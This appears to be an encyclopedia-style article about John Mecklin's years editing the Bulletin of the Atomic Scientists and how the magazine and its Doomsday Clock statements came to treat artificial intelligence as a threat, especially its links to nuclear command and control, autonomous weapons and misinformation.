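# John Mecklin, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and AI as a disruptive threat

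## John Mecklin, the Bulletin and how the Doomsday Clock is set

John Mecklin is a journalist who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from January 2014 until the summer of 2026. The Bulletin is a nonprofit magazine and website about man-made dangers. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making, which midnight represents. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the Clock and explains the setting each January in a published Clock statement. During Mecklin's years as editor, artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of the magazine and a named factor in setting the Clock.

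Mecklin gave interviews about the Clock, edited other people's articles about AI, and put his name to the Clock statement as its editor. Because of his job, most of the opinions in this work were not his own, though readers can easily mistake them for his.

### From the Houston Post to the Bulletin

Mecklin studied psychology at Indiana University and public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013). He did investigative work for the Houston Post and reported on the 1991 Gulf War from Iraq and Saudi Arabia. After that he mostly ran magazines, first newsweeklies in San Francisco and Phoenix, then High Country News, which reports on the American West, and Miller-McCune, a national magazine about research-based answers to policy problems that later became Pacific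 Standard. Writers working under him won the George Polk Award and other major reporting prizes, according to his official Bulletin biography, *John Mecklin*.

Mecklin first noticed the Bulletin in the early 1990s, when a writer at another publication was researching the modernization of a tactical nuclear weapon and kept finding Bulletin articles. Sam Martin (2015) recorded the story in *After Hiroshima Research interview*, for a British research project. Mecklin was impressed that experts wrote the articles and experienced journalists helped them appeal to ordinary readers.

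When Mecklin joined the Bulletin in 2011, it was "kind of a thin operation", with everybody doing a dozen jobs, he recalls in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025). The article is a conversation with Kennette Benedict, the executive director who later appointed him editor. As deputy editor, he oversaw coverage of biological and chemical weapons and of "emerging threats" in other fields, which would later include AI. He also conceived a three-issue series on how Germany, France and the United States might give up commercial nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. On January 1, 2014, he succeeded Mindy Kay Bricker in the top editorial job. The role covered both the free website and the bimonthly subscription magazine, according to the Bulletin's announcement of Benedict's successor, Rachel Bronson.

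Mecklin gave a retirement interview in June 2026, Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*, and expected to leave "in a couple months". The Bulletin announced his successor, Sharon Weinberger, in the first days of August, though some pages still list Mecklin as the current editor. Her appointment was the top item in the Bulletin's *What's new at the Bulletin* by August 3, and Columbia Journalism Review's *I'm an optimist at heart* also dates it to that month. Weinberger had been national security editor of the Wall Street Journal since 2022, according to Hachette's *Sharon Weinberger*, and has written books on nuclear weapons and on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

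Mecklin's exact last day as editor in chief is unclear, but August 2026 is a safe date for the handover. His official biography still gave him the title in late July, correctly at the time, and his byline is on a call for fellowship applications dated August 5, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026). *John Mecklin*, his profile at TANDO, a think tank where he is now a fellow, lists him as editor in chief from 2014 to 2026. The Clock statement of January 2026 was therefore the last of his editorship.

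### A magazine about the bomb, and then about more

The founders included Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Mecklin told Martin that many had joined the project to beat Nazi Germany to the weapon. Germany surrendered before the first test. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of the scientists were deeply troubled and wondered who would control such weapons in future. Their first issue, in December 1945, was a mimeographed newsletter, and the early articles argued strongly for international control. Scientists ran the publication by themselves until, Mecklin believes, the late 1970s.

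The Clock dates from 1947, when the scientists wanted a cover image for an issue and an artist drew a clock face at seven minutes to midnight. The hands stayed there for several years, until the Bulletin's scientists decided that moving them back and forth would be a good way to show that the danger had changed. The setting has since ranged from 17 minutes, after the Cold War, to 85 seconds, the closest ever, which the board chose on January 27, 2026. Mecklin told Salon that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation". He defended it as a judgment by some 18 leading experts that, by his estimate, reaches tens or even hundreds of millions of people.

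The Bulletin has long faced the question of how far it should look beyond nuclear weapons, and Mecklin usually answers it by quoting Eugene Rabinowitch, the founding editor. Rabinowitch wrote that the founders had expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin quoted the sentence in his 2025 conversation with Benedict and again in the Salon interview, and the Bulletin uses it in describing its mission. The sentence supports the claim that the Bulletin's remit was broad from the beginning, but it is very general. Rabinowitch was explaining why the public would need a long education in "the realities of the scientific age", and his sentence is no help in deciding which technologies the Bulletin should consider or how much each should count.

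The magazine covered other dangers long before the Clock did, running a cover story on global warming in 1978. Benedict led the formal change to the Clock in 2007. She had arrived in October 2005 from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, to find an organization that could barely meet its payroll and a magazine she considered "all over the map", with articles on human rights and regional conflicts alongside the science. She wanted to bring the magazine back to science and technology, and she saw the Clock as the way to reach a broad public. She persuaded the board to redesign the Clock and to count climate change and other technologies in setting it, over the protests of some members who feared this would dilute the mission. The Bulletin unveiled the new Clock on January 17, 2007, at a joint event that linked the Royal Society in London with an auditorium lent by the American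 Association for the Advancement of Science and was carried live on CNN.

AI had no category of its own in the coverage that followed. Mecklin recalls that the Bulletin formally adopted climate and biotechnology in 2007, and that biotechnology then meant mainly biological warfare. When he arrived four years later, there were three coverage areas: nuclear, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity, he says, "eventually morphed into disruptive technologies". He gives no date for the change, but the new name probably took hold some years after he arrived. At the end of 2013 the Bulletin still described this part of its work as chemical weapons and "emerging technologies in the life sciences", and in September 2015 Mecklin himself was filing AI under "emerging threats". He says he saw the change of name as an opportunity, having already taken an interest in AI, but he does not claim to have invented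 the name.

The Bulletin uses the heading "disruptive technologies" for dangerous technologies other than nuclear weapons and the causes of climate change. Mecklin calls the category a "grab bag". The Bulletin sometimes includes biosecurity in it and sometimes lists biosecurity separately, and its *2025 Annual Report* does both. Mecklin's test for including a technology is whether it could threaten civilization, which is also what he means by an existential threat. He told Salon that a few people might survive a nuclear war, but nothing like the present way of life would. Other writers often use "existential threat" much more narrowly, to mean human extinction.

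A technology can also matter as a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes other dangers worse or harder to manage, whether or not it is a catastrophe in itself. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, for example, a fake audio clip circulated in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert, according to an article that won the Bulletin's 2025 prize for young writers. Such a clip can be dangerous without any superhuman machine. Technologies included under the heading also did not have to rank equally with the other threats. Bronson, who ran the organization after Benedict, said in an oral history for the Nuclear Museum that the newer technologies did not yet "rise to the level of climate change and nuclear weapons", although she too credited Rabinowitch with foreseeing them.

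The Bulletin's audience grew a great deal under Mecklin, though the growth figures are his own. In December 2025 he put the website's readership at roughly 600,000 people a month, "15 or 20 times" what it had been when he arrived. That would imply a starting point of 30,000 to 40,000. Six months later he gave Salon the same multiple, but for the Bulletin's "reach", and counted from 2014 instead of 2011. He cited no early figures on either occasion. In its annual report, the organization more cautiously puts the current number at "more than 500,000". Mecklin gives much of the credit for the young and international readership to Benedict's decision, before Mecklin arrived, to drop print and go digital.

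### Who decides, and who writes it down

The present arrangement dates from 2008, a year after Benedict's reform widened the Clock's scope, when she split the Bulletin's single board in two. The governing board handles money and communications, while the Science and Security Board advises on editorial content and decides the position of the Clock's hand. *The Bulletin welcomes new Board members* (2016), a Bulletin notice preserved on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, describes the Science and Security Board's members as both the magazine's editorial board and the body that sets the Clock. Bricker, in her farewell as editor for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thanked them for advice "at any time of the day or night".

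Each year's setting of the clock begins with discussion, which Mecklin described to Martin in 2015. The board meets a couple of times, for hours, with Bulletin staff and members of the organization's other boards. Specialists in each coverage area come prepared to discuss their own subject. Mecklin described the talk as deep and "at times impassioned", and wished that outsiders could sometimes hear it. The discussions are secret, however. He compared the secrecy to "picking the new Pope" and declined to say more because people might get wrong ideas. His account is more than ten years old and the details may have changed, but he evidently attended the meetings.

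The Science and Security Board also consults the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists and public figures. The sponsors included 16 Nobel laureates in 2016 and eight by January 2026, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*. One sponsor, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, took part in the Bulletin's public debate on AI as an existential risk in November 2025. The sponsors advise, but the Science and Security Board alone makes the decision. Among the things Mecklin would not discuss is whether its members settle disagreements by vote or by talking until they agree.

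Membership changes over time, which matters when comparing statements from different years. In June 2026, for instance, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) added Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in open-source intelligence and nuclear risks in Asia.

The Bulletin announces the Clock's setting at a public event in January. Its newsletter advertising the 2026 event, reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026), listed remarks by Maria Ressa, a Nobel Prize winner, and by members of the Science and Security Board. It did not list Mecklin as a speaker. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, is responsible for the Clock as an institution, and her duties include its "management", according to The DropTimes' *Alexandra Bell*.

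The title page of the 2026 statement has the Science and Security Board in the author's position and, below it, the line "Editor, John Mecklin". This seems to mean that the board issued the text and Mecklin edited it. It is less clear how much of the prose is his. Bricker called the Bulletin's editing "stringent", and Mecklin admired the Bulletin for helping experts write readable English, so he may well have changed many of the sentences. But neither the Martin interview nor the Salon one, though both deal with the Clock at some length, covers who writes the first draft, how many drafts there are, or whether the board approves the final wording line by line.

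Mecklin fairly consistently describes the decision as the board's. In the Salon interview, he said the board set the Clock because "they" view the nuclear risk as extreme, though in the same sentence he called it "my science and security board", which could suggest that it answered to him. When Martin asked him why there had been no nuclear war since 1945, he offered an opinion and then played it down by saying he was "just the editor". A Clock statement is good evidence of what the board was willing to publish in its own name, but Mecklin's interviews and signed articles are much better evidence of what he thought.

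## Mecklin's view of AI and the debates his magazine printed

Mecklin dates his interest in AI to about 2006, five years before he joined the Bulletin. In his 2025 conversation with Benedict, he said he had lived near a small institute that worked on advanced AI projects and used to go to evening presentations by a man he knew there. The presentations convinced him that AI "was going to be a major deal". In a note, he identified the place as the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida. Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA, led it at the time. The date deserves some caution, because the memory was almost twenty years old and AI's importance was widely recognized by the time Mecklin told the story. Benedict supports the general account, since she remembered AI as one of the first subjects he raised on arriving.

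Mecklin says he was "just interested in" AI at first, but doesn't say what he had expected it to do. The Bulletin ran stories about the ethics of AI fairly early, and he believes these made it a natural place for people with darker worries. He also credits Martin Rees, the British astronomer who hosted the London half of the 2007 Clock launch, with recognizing early that AI was a potentially existential risk.

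### From a list of dangers to an arms race

Mecklin's November 2018 editorial, *The new threat matrix*, introduced a magazine issue about technologies that become more dangerous in combination. He listed AI with cyberweapons, synthetic biology and advanced robotics as potential threats to the future of civilization. He raised most of the specific dangers as questions, asking whether AI and cyberweapons together could undermine the nuclear balance, whether swarms of cooperating drones could give a country a sudden advantage on the battlefield, and whether using AI with gene editing might produce crops that cope better with climate change or go badly wrong. He described these possibilities as expert assessments, not science fiction, and wanted governments to address them. The editorial does not mention superintelligence, and nearly all the dangers it associates with AI involve another technology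 as well.

Two years later he described the category more narrowly. He told E. Tammy Kim of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that about 40 percent of the Bulletin's focus was nuclear and 40 percent was climate, with disruptive technologies as a sort of "threat multiplier of the first two". The remark comes from CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a later interview that looked back on Kim's article. By those figures, AI had some part of the remaining fifth. It also mattered mainly for its effect on the nuclear and climate threats, a weaker claim than he had made for it in 2018.

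On May 30, 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as Goudarzi (2023) reported for the Bulletin. A week later CJR published the later interview, an email exchange in which Mike Laws asked Mecklin for his own "take". Mecklin replied that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible downsides of AI seriously and begin crafting "management regimes" for it. He did not say whether he thought extinction was at all likely.

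Laws then asked whether AI was a threat in its own right or only through things like automated weapons. Mecklin answered with other people's views, writing that scientists and policy experts had "significant differences of opinion" about whether and when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and that the Science and Security Board had discussed those differences. He treated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the same thing. Many writers use artificial general intelligence to mean AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, so someone can expect it soon and still doubt superintelligence. Asked for his favorite film about the end of the world, Mecklin chose *Fail Safe*, which is about nuclear weapons.

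The magazine's September 2023 issue covered "the hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the introduction "on behalf of" Mecklin, the editor in chief, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) newsletter. A library catalog lists the piece as Mecklin (2023), *Introduction*, with him as the main author, which could mislead anyone researching his opinions. He presumably approved the text, or at least found it fit to print, but that is weak evidence that he agreed with it, and the wording should not be quoted as his.

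By December 2025 Mecklin was talking about superintelligence directly. He told Benedict that the Bulletin had become a place for people who worry that humans might build a superintelligence, which could then "turn us all into pets or kill us all". He was describing other people's concern, and his phrasing was a little flippant. But he also praised Rees for being early to the subject, so he seems to have taken the possibility seriously, without committing himself to how likely it was. He was much less guarded about nuclear weapons, writing in the same article that he believed this was the most dangerous time in the nuclear era.

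Mecklin made his bluntest remark on AI in the June 2026 interview with Salon, when he said that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an AI arms race "which doesn't have to be" and that smart leaders would negotiate a way out. He called the race expensive, unproductive and dangerous, but did not say whether the danger came from AI itself or from the rivalry. He also complained that the high-tech industry had joined the oil and gas industry in spending heavily to fend off regulation. When the interviewer brought up Altman and the suspicion that AI companies profit from frightening people, Mecklin answered by talking about the defense budget. He did not include AI when he listed the ways a nuclear war might begin (a false reading from a sensor, a "small" tactical strike that escalates, a commander able to launch on his own).

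A month later, Mecklin co-wrote *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), which covered an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican. They warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. Over a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on July 16. It called for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Because the warning came from the assembly, the article is poor evidence that Mecklin had added AI to his own list of likely causes of nuclear war.

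Mecklin's view of AI changed less than the growth in the Bulletin's coverage might suggest. He already thought in 2018 that AI could threaten civilization. In 2023 he hoped only that governments would start managing the technology, but by 2026 he had a definite political complaint about an arms race that he thought leaders could avoid. He reported other people's views on superintelligence in 2023 and 2025, but never gave his own odds.

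### Is AI like the bomb?

When Laws suggested that Goudarzi's article was skeptical of the extinction warning, Mecklin denied that the Bulletin had a single position on it. Staff and contributors had always offered "a variety of views—some conflicting", he said. As an example, he pointed to a Newsweek article from the month before, "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", which the Bulletin's chief executive had coauthored. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so this one may make a stronger comparison than the authors intended.

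The comparison has obvious appeal for the Bulletin, which Manhattan Project scientists founded. Laws asked whether AI developers who raise the alarm about their own systems were so different from those scientists. Mecklin did not take up the parallel. If the parallel holds, it supports putting AI under some form of international control, as the founders wanted for the bomb.

Shortly before the 2024 American election, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an article by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero on what the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "captures and misses". *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), criticizes the analogy more sharply. It agrees that advances in AI demand urgent policy responses, but argues that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple. It also calls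 the comparison risky, because all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. The essay suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, which would be just as man-made as the blast but slower and more indirect.

That seems a better fit for most of the AI dangers the Bulletin covered, which build up through other systems. The bomb analogy also doesn't account well for AI's potential benefits, since few people claim similar benefits for nuclear weapons outside the theory of deterrence. In September 2023 the Bulletin published two professors who argued that AI could help mitigate risks to humanity and that people should be more scared of humans, and a later article by Abi Olvera argued that AI could strengthen democracy.

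### Present harms against speculative ones

In *Popping the chatbot hype balloon* (2023), Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's disruptive technologies editor, argued for paying attention to existing problems. She divided the worries about chatbots into two groups. The concrete ones are that chatbots can repeat existing biases on a large scale, harvest personal data and spread misinformation. The others concern machines that might develop human-like cognition. She argued that people can judge these worries better once they understand how chatbots work and how much human labor and data go into them. Seen that way, she concluded, the systems are innovative but "hardly the stuff of science fiction". Mecklin had used nearly the same phrase in 2018, but to insist that the dangers were real.

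Goudarzi's method works well on the chatbots of 2023. If a program's fluency comes from enormous amounts of human writing and correction, its fluency does not prove that it has a mind. The method is less effective as an answer to people who fear what later systems will be able to do, because a system can be dangerous without a human-like mind and the explanation covers only the machines it describes.

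The more practical dispute is over whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's existing harms. Goudarzi's report on the extinction statement quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused AI executives of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias. Walter Scheirer similarly asked for policies that focus on "real—not speculative—concerns" in one of the memos to Donald Trump that the Bulletin published around the start of his second term. Whether the warnings do distract people is an empirical question that the Bulletin's contributors did not settle. Mecklin's reply to Laws contains a partial answer to the complaint, though he did not offer it as one. He hoped the warnings would produce rules for "the broad range of technologies" that people call AI, and rules that broad would presumably cover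 the existing harms too.

The magazine also gave space to the other camp. In October 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who has become one of the most prominent people worried about it. He discussed taboos among researchers and why top experts disagree about the risk, and called for "a humanity defense organization". Two years later, Goudarzi (2025) set out the disagreement in *Introduction* without taking a side. Some experts expect human-level AI soon, while others think present methods cannot scale that far and that the hype hides immediate harms. She quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who saw "nowhere near a consensus view" on the next decade of AI and called this a radical uncertainty in its own right.

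### Nuclear stability, nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Contributors who worried about AI and nuclear war mostly made arguments that did not depend on superintelligence. Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher who has also written for the Bulletin, made one such argument in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018). Computers can already search thousands of photographs for patterns that people would miss. A more advanced system might combine drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an enemy's weapons and defenses. The enemy might then conclude that a first strike could destroy its forces before it could hit back. Since nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hit back, it would scramble to restore its position by any means it could find. "Autonomous systems don't need to kill people to undermine stability", Geist said. This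 could happen even if the surveillance did not work very well, as long as the enemy believed it did.

Matthew Kroenig was less alarmed. He wrote about disruptive technology and nuclear risk for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with Bharath Gopalaswamy, and returned to the argument in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig 2021). He starts from the same premise as Geist, that neither side gains from striking first if the other can still destroy it, but he argues that the effect of a new technology depends on which countries get it. He thinks emerging technologies will probably reinforce existing stability if the United States and its allies build them into their forces. This is a useful correction to discussions that ignore who has the technology, but it does not really answer Geist's worry. An American lead in finding hidden missiles would make Russia or China feel exposed,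 and frightened governments can start wars even when the stronger side has no intention of attacking.

Nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems governments use to monitor their nuclear weapons and order or withhold their use, came up repeatedly during Mecklin's editorship. Lazaroff (2018), in *Dawn of a New Armageddon*, discussed it through her own experience of the false alarm of a nuclear attack in Hawaii in January 2018. She described an arms race in emerging technologies alongside the one in weapons, and considered AI tools to support nuclear decisions possible in the near term. She also feared a terrorist cyberattack on command and control. Her story makes a good case for caution about anything that adds errors or shortens the time to decide, though the Hawaii alarm did not test AI. In another of the memos to Trump, Johnathan Falcone urged the president to develop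 AI guidelines specifically for nuclear command and control.

Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin developed this line further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the magazine published on October 2, 2026, about two months after Mecklin handed over to Weinberger. They argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and burying leaders in information during a crisis. They place the failure in the people making the decision, so their position is closer to that of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* than the titles suggest.

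The Bulletin's coverage of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each strike, paid as much attention to who builds and buys them as to the weapons themselves. Mecklin interviewed Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, for the magazine about global power in the AI age. In July 2026, near the end of his editorship, the magazine published Bernice Yeung's long investigation, *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Yeung describes how AI has sped up the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps that lead from information to an enemy's death. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that investment in military technology deters unnecessary wars. Frank Kendall, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks armed forces will adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, so they must manage it and keep applying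 the laws of armed conflict. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, replies that a conscientious military should not take "move fast and break things" as its motto.

### The AI Power Trip and who paid for it

Yeung wrote mainly about money and influence. She followed nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizable stake in a company that had. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

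She also traced the growth of "other transaction" agreements, contracts that let the Pentagon skip many of its purchasing rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Technology executives had lobbied for more of them. Kendall, who had encouraged the contracts in some cases while in office, warned Yeung of their "potential for abuse". The figures are clear evidence that the companies tried harder to influence policy and that policy changed in their favor. They are weaker evidence that one caused the other because, as Yeung reports, defense leaders had wanted faster access to commercial technology for years. She also notes that the companies still spend far less on influence than the five biggest traditional contractors.

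The investigation closely matches a project that the Bulletin had announced the previous autumn, and probably came out of it. In its October 6 newsletter, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), the Bulletin promised a year of reporting on how the developers of AI were gaining control of governance, information, energy and the "military-industrial complex". It named the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, as the project's supporter. The institute's grant page, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), lists $315,975 as the "amount recommended" for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems.

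The Future of Life Institute has a stake in what the public thinks of those developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and more than 134,000 people have signed that statement. It also runs a national advertising campaign for AI regulation and supports creators who raise awareness of the issue. Reporting that showed AI companies buying influence would help its cause, regardless of its accuracy.

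The institute had other connections with the Bulletin. Jaan Tallinn, one of its cofounders, is a Bulletin sponsor. Three of its people, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark, had written on AI and nuclear risk for the Bulletin by early 2025, before the grant.

The Bulletin links to its Editorial Independence Policy at the foot of its web pages. Such policies normally keep funders out of decisions about individual stories. They do much less to limit funders' influence over the choice of subject, and here the grant specified the subject. A donor can get a year of investigations into AI companies instead of, for example, a year on the uses of AI in medicine, without editing any of the stories.

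Several facts make the arrangement less worrying. The Bulletin named the donor when it announced the series, and Mecklin mentioned the "significant funding" in print two months later without being asked. He had been interested in AI for at least a decade before the money arrived. The topic also suited critics like Bender at least as well as it suited people who fear superintelligence, because it concerned what companies are doing now. On Yeung's article, the Bulletin disclosed even a much smaller interest, noting that she had joined a copyright settlement with Anthropic that would pay authors around $3,000 a book and that she had not yet received anything. The funding could still have subtly influenced which stories the editors thought worth a year's work, and the best protection against that would be similar reporting on organizations that campaign against AI, including the Future of Life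 Institute.

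## What the Doomsday Clock statements say about AI

The Bulletin's contributors could contradict one another in print, but the Science and Security Board has to publish a single statement each January on behalf of all its members. Mecklin did more to produce it than his title of editor suggests. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin at the time, thanked him in her preface to the 2019 statement, *A new abnormal*, for helping to blend different viewpoints into one text, which she called "no easy feat". In a note accompanying the 2020 statement, *It is 100 seconds to midnight*, she called him "the writer of this report" and credited the ideas to the board. Mecklin therefore probably wrote many of the sentences about AI, at least in part.

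The statements generally explain the Clock's setting and discuss each area of concern at greater length. The discussion covers many things that the board does not give as reasons for moving the Clock. AI was in the discussion by January 2016 at the latest and was also in the explanation by 2025, though its rise in prominence was far from steady.

| Year | Clock time | Role the board gave AI |
|---|---|---|
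| 2015 | 3 minutes (moved from 5) | None in the main reasons for the move |
| 2016 | 3 minutes | Possible global risk, mainly from robotic weapons |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes (moved) | Future risk from "autonomous machine systems" |
| 2018 | 2 minutes (moved) | Autonomous weapons, without the term AI |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | Autonomous weapons; need for international management |
| 2020 | 100 seconds (moved) | Weapons and military command and control |
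| 2021 | 100 seconds | No mention |
| 2022–2023 | 100 seconds, then 90 (moved) | None in the main reason for the 2023 move, the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | False information and military uses; existential risk "highly contested" |
| 2025 | 89 seconds (moved) | Biological weapons, military decisions, false information |
| 2026 | 85 seconds (moved) | Pathogen design, military decisions, weak regulation, false information |

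### Robotic weapons and false information, 2015 to 2021

The board moved the Clock two minutes closer to midnight in January 2015, as Our World's *Climate and Nuclear Arms Pushing World Closer to Doomsday* reported. It blamed unchecked climate change, the modernization of nuclear weapons and the size of the arsenals. A year later it left the Clock unchanged. The board thought the Iran nuclear agreement and the Paris climate accord were real achievements, but that other nuclear and climate news had been bad enough to at least cancel them out. AI was not part of that reasoning. In a short passage later in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board listed AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", with biotechnology and cyber technology as possible sources of global risk. It called in very general terms for stronger regulatory institutions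 and new forums for exploring the risks, and said it had given the same advice the year before.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) is the easiest of the statements to misread. Near the beginning, the board gave its reasons for moving the clock forward 30 seconds: failure to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, Donald Trump's comments on both, rising nationalism, and Russian hacking and deception around the American election. It announced the move "for these reasons" several pages before the section on emerging technologies. The technology that contributed to the move was therefore mostly the internet.

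The later section covers "autonomous machine systems", a phrase broad enough to include self-driving cars. The board worried most about weapons that would decide to kill without human input. It called such threats "limited at the current time" but thought they could become existential in the coming decades if poorly governed. The term "artificial intelligence" appears only in Bronson's preface.

Some outside accounts gave AI more emphasis than the board had. MeriTalk, a trade publication about government technology, listed AI among the rapid changes that had added to the scientists' sense of urgency. The Future of Life Institute (2017) listed both AI and climate change as growing existential threats.

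In 2018 the board moved the Clock another 30 seconds, chiefly because of North Korea's weapons program, other nuclear dangers, and the United States' retreat from its usual role in the world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) does not use the term AI, but the board again discussed autonomous weapons and asked countries to create institutions to deal with their misuse.

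In 2019, the board used the phrase "new abnormal" to describe a world in which information warfare was making two existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change, harder to address. The Clock stayed at two minutes to midnight, and the board warned readers not to take this as a sign of stability. The board now mentioned AI by name, and wrote that "machine intelligence" was advancing at a "rapid and largely unmanaged pace". Its main worry about AI was still autonomous weapons. The board also said that the international community must develop a cooperative system to get the benefits of AI while reducing the dangers, but it did not include this in the six practical steps at the end of the statement.

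In 2020 the board named nuclear war and climate change as the two existential dangers and "cyber-enabled information warfare" as the threat multiplier. These conditions had existed the year before, when the Clock did not move. The board moved it 20 seconds closer to midnight in 2020 because political leaders were dismantling the treaties and institutions that had kept the dangers under some control. The press release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), listed nuclear weapons, climate change and online disinformation as the three worsening factors.

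AI was not one of them, though the board had become more specific about it. The board wrote that armed forces were already using AI in command and control, and that research had shown such systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. It argued that humans should therefore keep nuclear command and control firmly in their own hands. The board also warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, but it treated them as an information problem and did not mention that AI is used to make them.

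A year after describing AI's progress as "frenzied", the board dropped the subject. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) is mostly about the pandemic, the false information that made it deadlier, and what both implied for nuclear and climate policy. The pandemic probably took AI's place in the statement. Nothing in the text suggests the board had become less worried about AI.

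### The existential question, 2023 to 2025

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's public release, the board moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. It took up generative AI properly a year later, when it left the Clock unchanged. In the technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board called the "dramatic advance" of such systems the year's most significant development in disruptive technology.

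The board reported that some respected experts feared existential risks from further progress in AI, while others considered this speculative and a distraction from present harms. The board itself argued that AI can only threaten people physically if someone links it to a device that can change the physical world. It said that connecting "the metaphorical nuclear launch button to ChatGPT" would threaten humanity's existence, but that the threat would come from the nuclear weapons. It noted that researchers had recently made a link of this general kind by coupling language models to a robotic laboratory that made new materials. The board accepted that people could endanger humanity's existence by unwisely handing control of such physical systems to AI.

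The example shows what the board wanted people to focus on, but it is less convincing as a way of assigning blame. If the launch would not have happened without ChatGPT, ChatGPT was as much a cause of the disaster as the warheads were, and a government trying to prevent such a disaster could reasonably work on either.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) repeats much of this section, with two changes. In 2024 the board had attributed the phrase "highly speculative" to other experts. In 2025 it used the phrase itself to describe the possibility that AI could be an existential threat on its own, while adding that the dangers would grow as companies released more models. The board also broadened its rule about physical links, saying that AI could also do physical harm through "decisions that humans make about that world".

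This was a sensible correction, since an AI system could mislead a president in a crisis without being connected to any missile. But the rule no longer excludes much, because almost anything an AI system might do to people would involve either a device or a human decision.

The board moved the Clock one second in 2025, explaining that dangerous trends had continued and that leaders had failed to change course. It now counted AI among those trends. In the opening pages, the board wrote that AI had increased the risk that terrorists or governments could design biological weapons, that armed forces were using AI to choose targets, and that AI made false information easier to spread and harder to detect. As evidence for the military claim, it cited reports of AI targeting in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza, as well as Russian public statements about putting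 AI into nuclear command and control.

The Bulletin's 2025 press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), also named AI as a factor in the Clock's setting. In it, Herb Lin, the board member who later coauthored the Bulletin's article on AI and nuclear war, asked "how and when, if at all," AI should support decisions about launching missiles, even if a human always makes the final decision.

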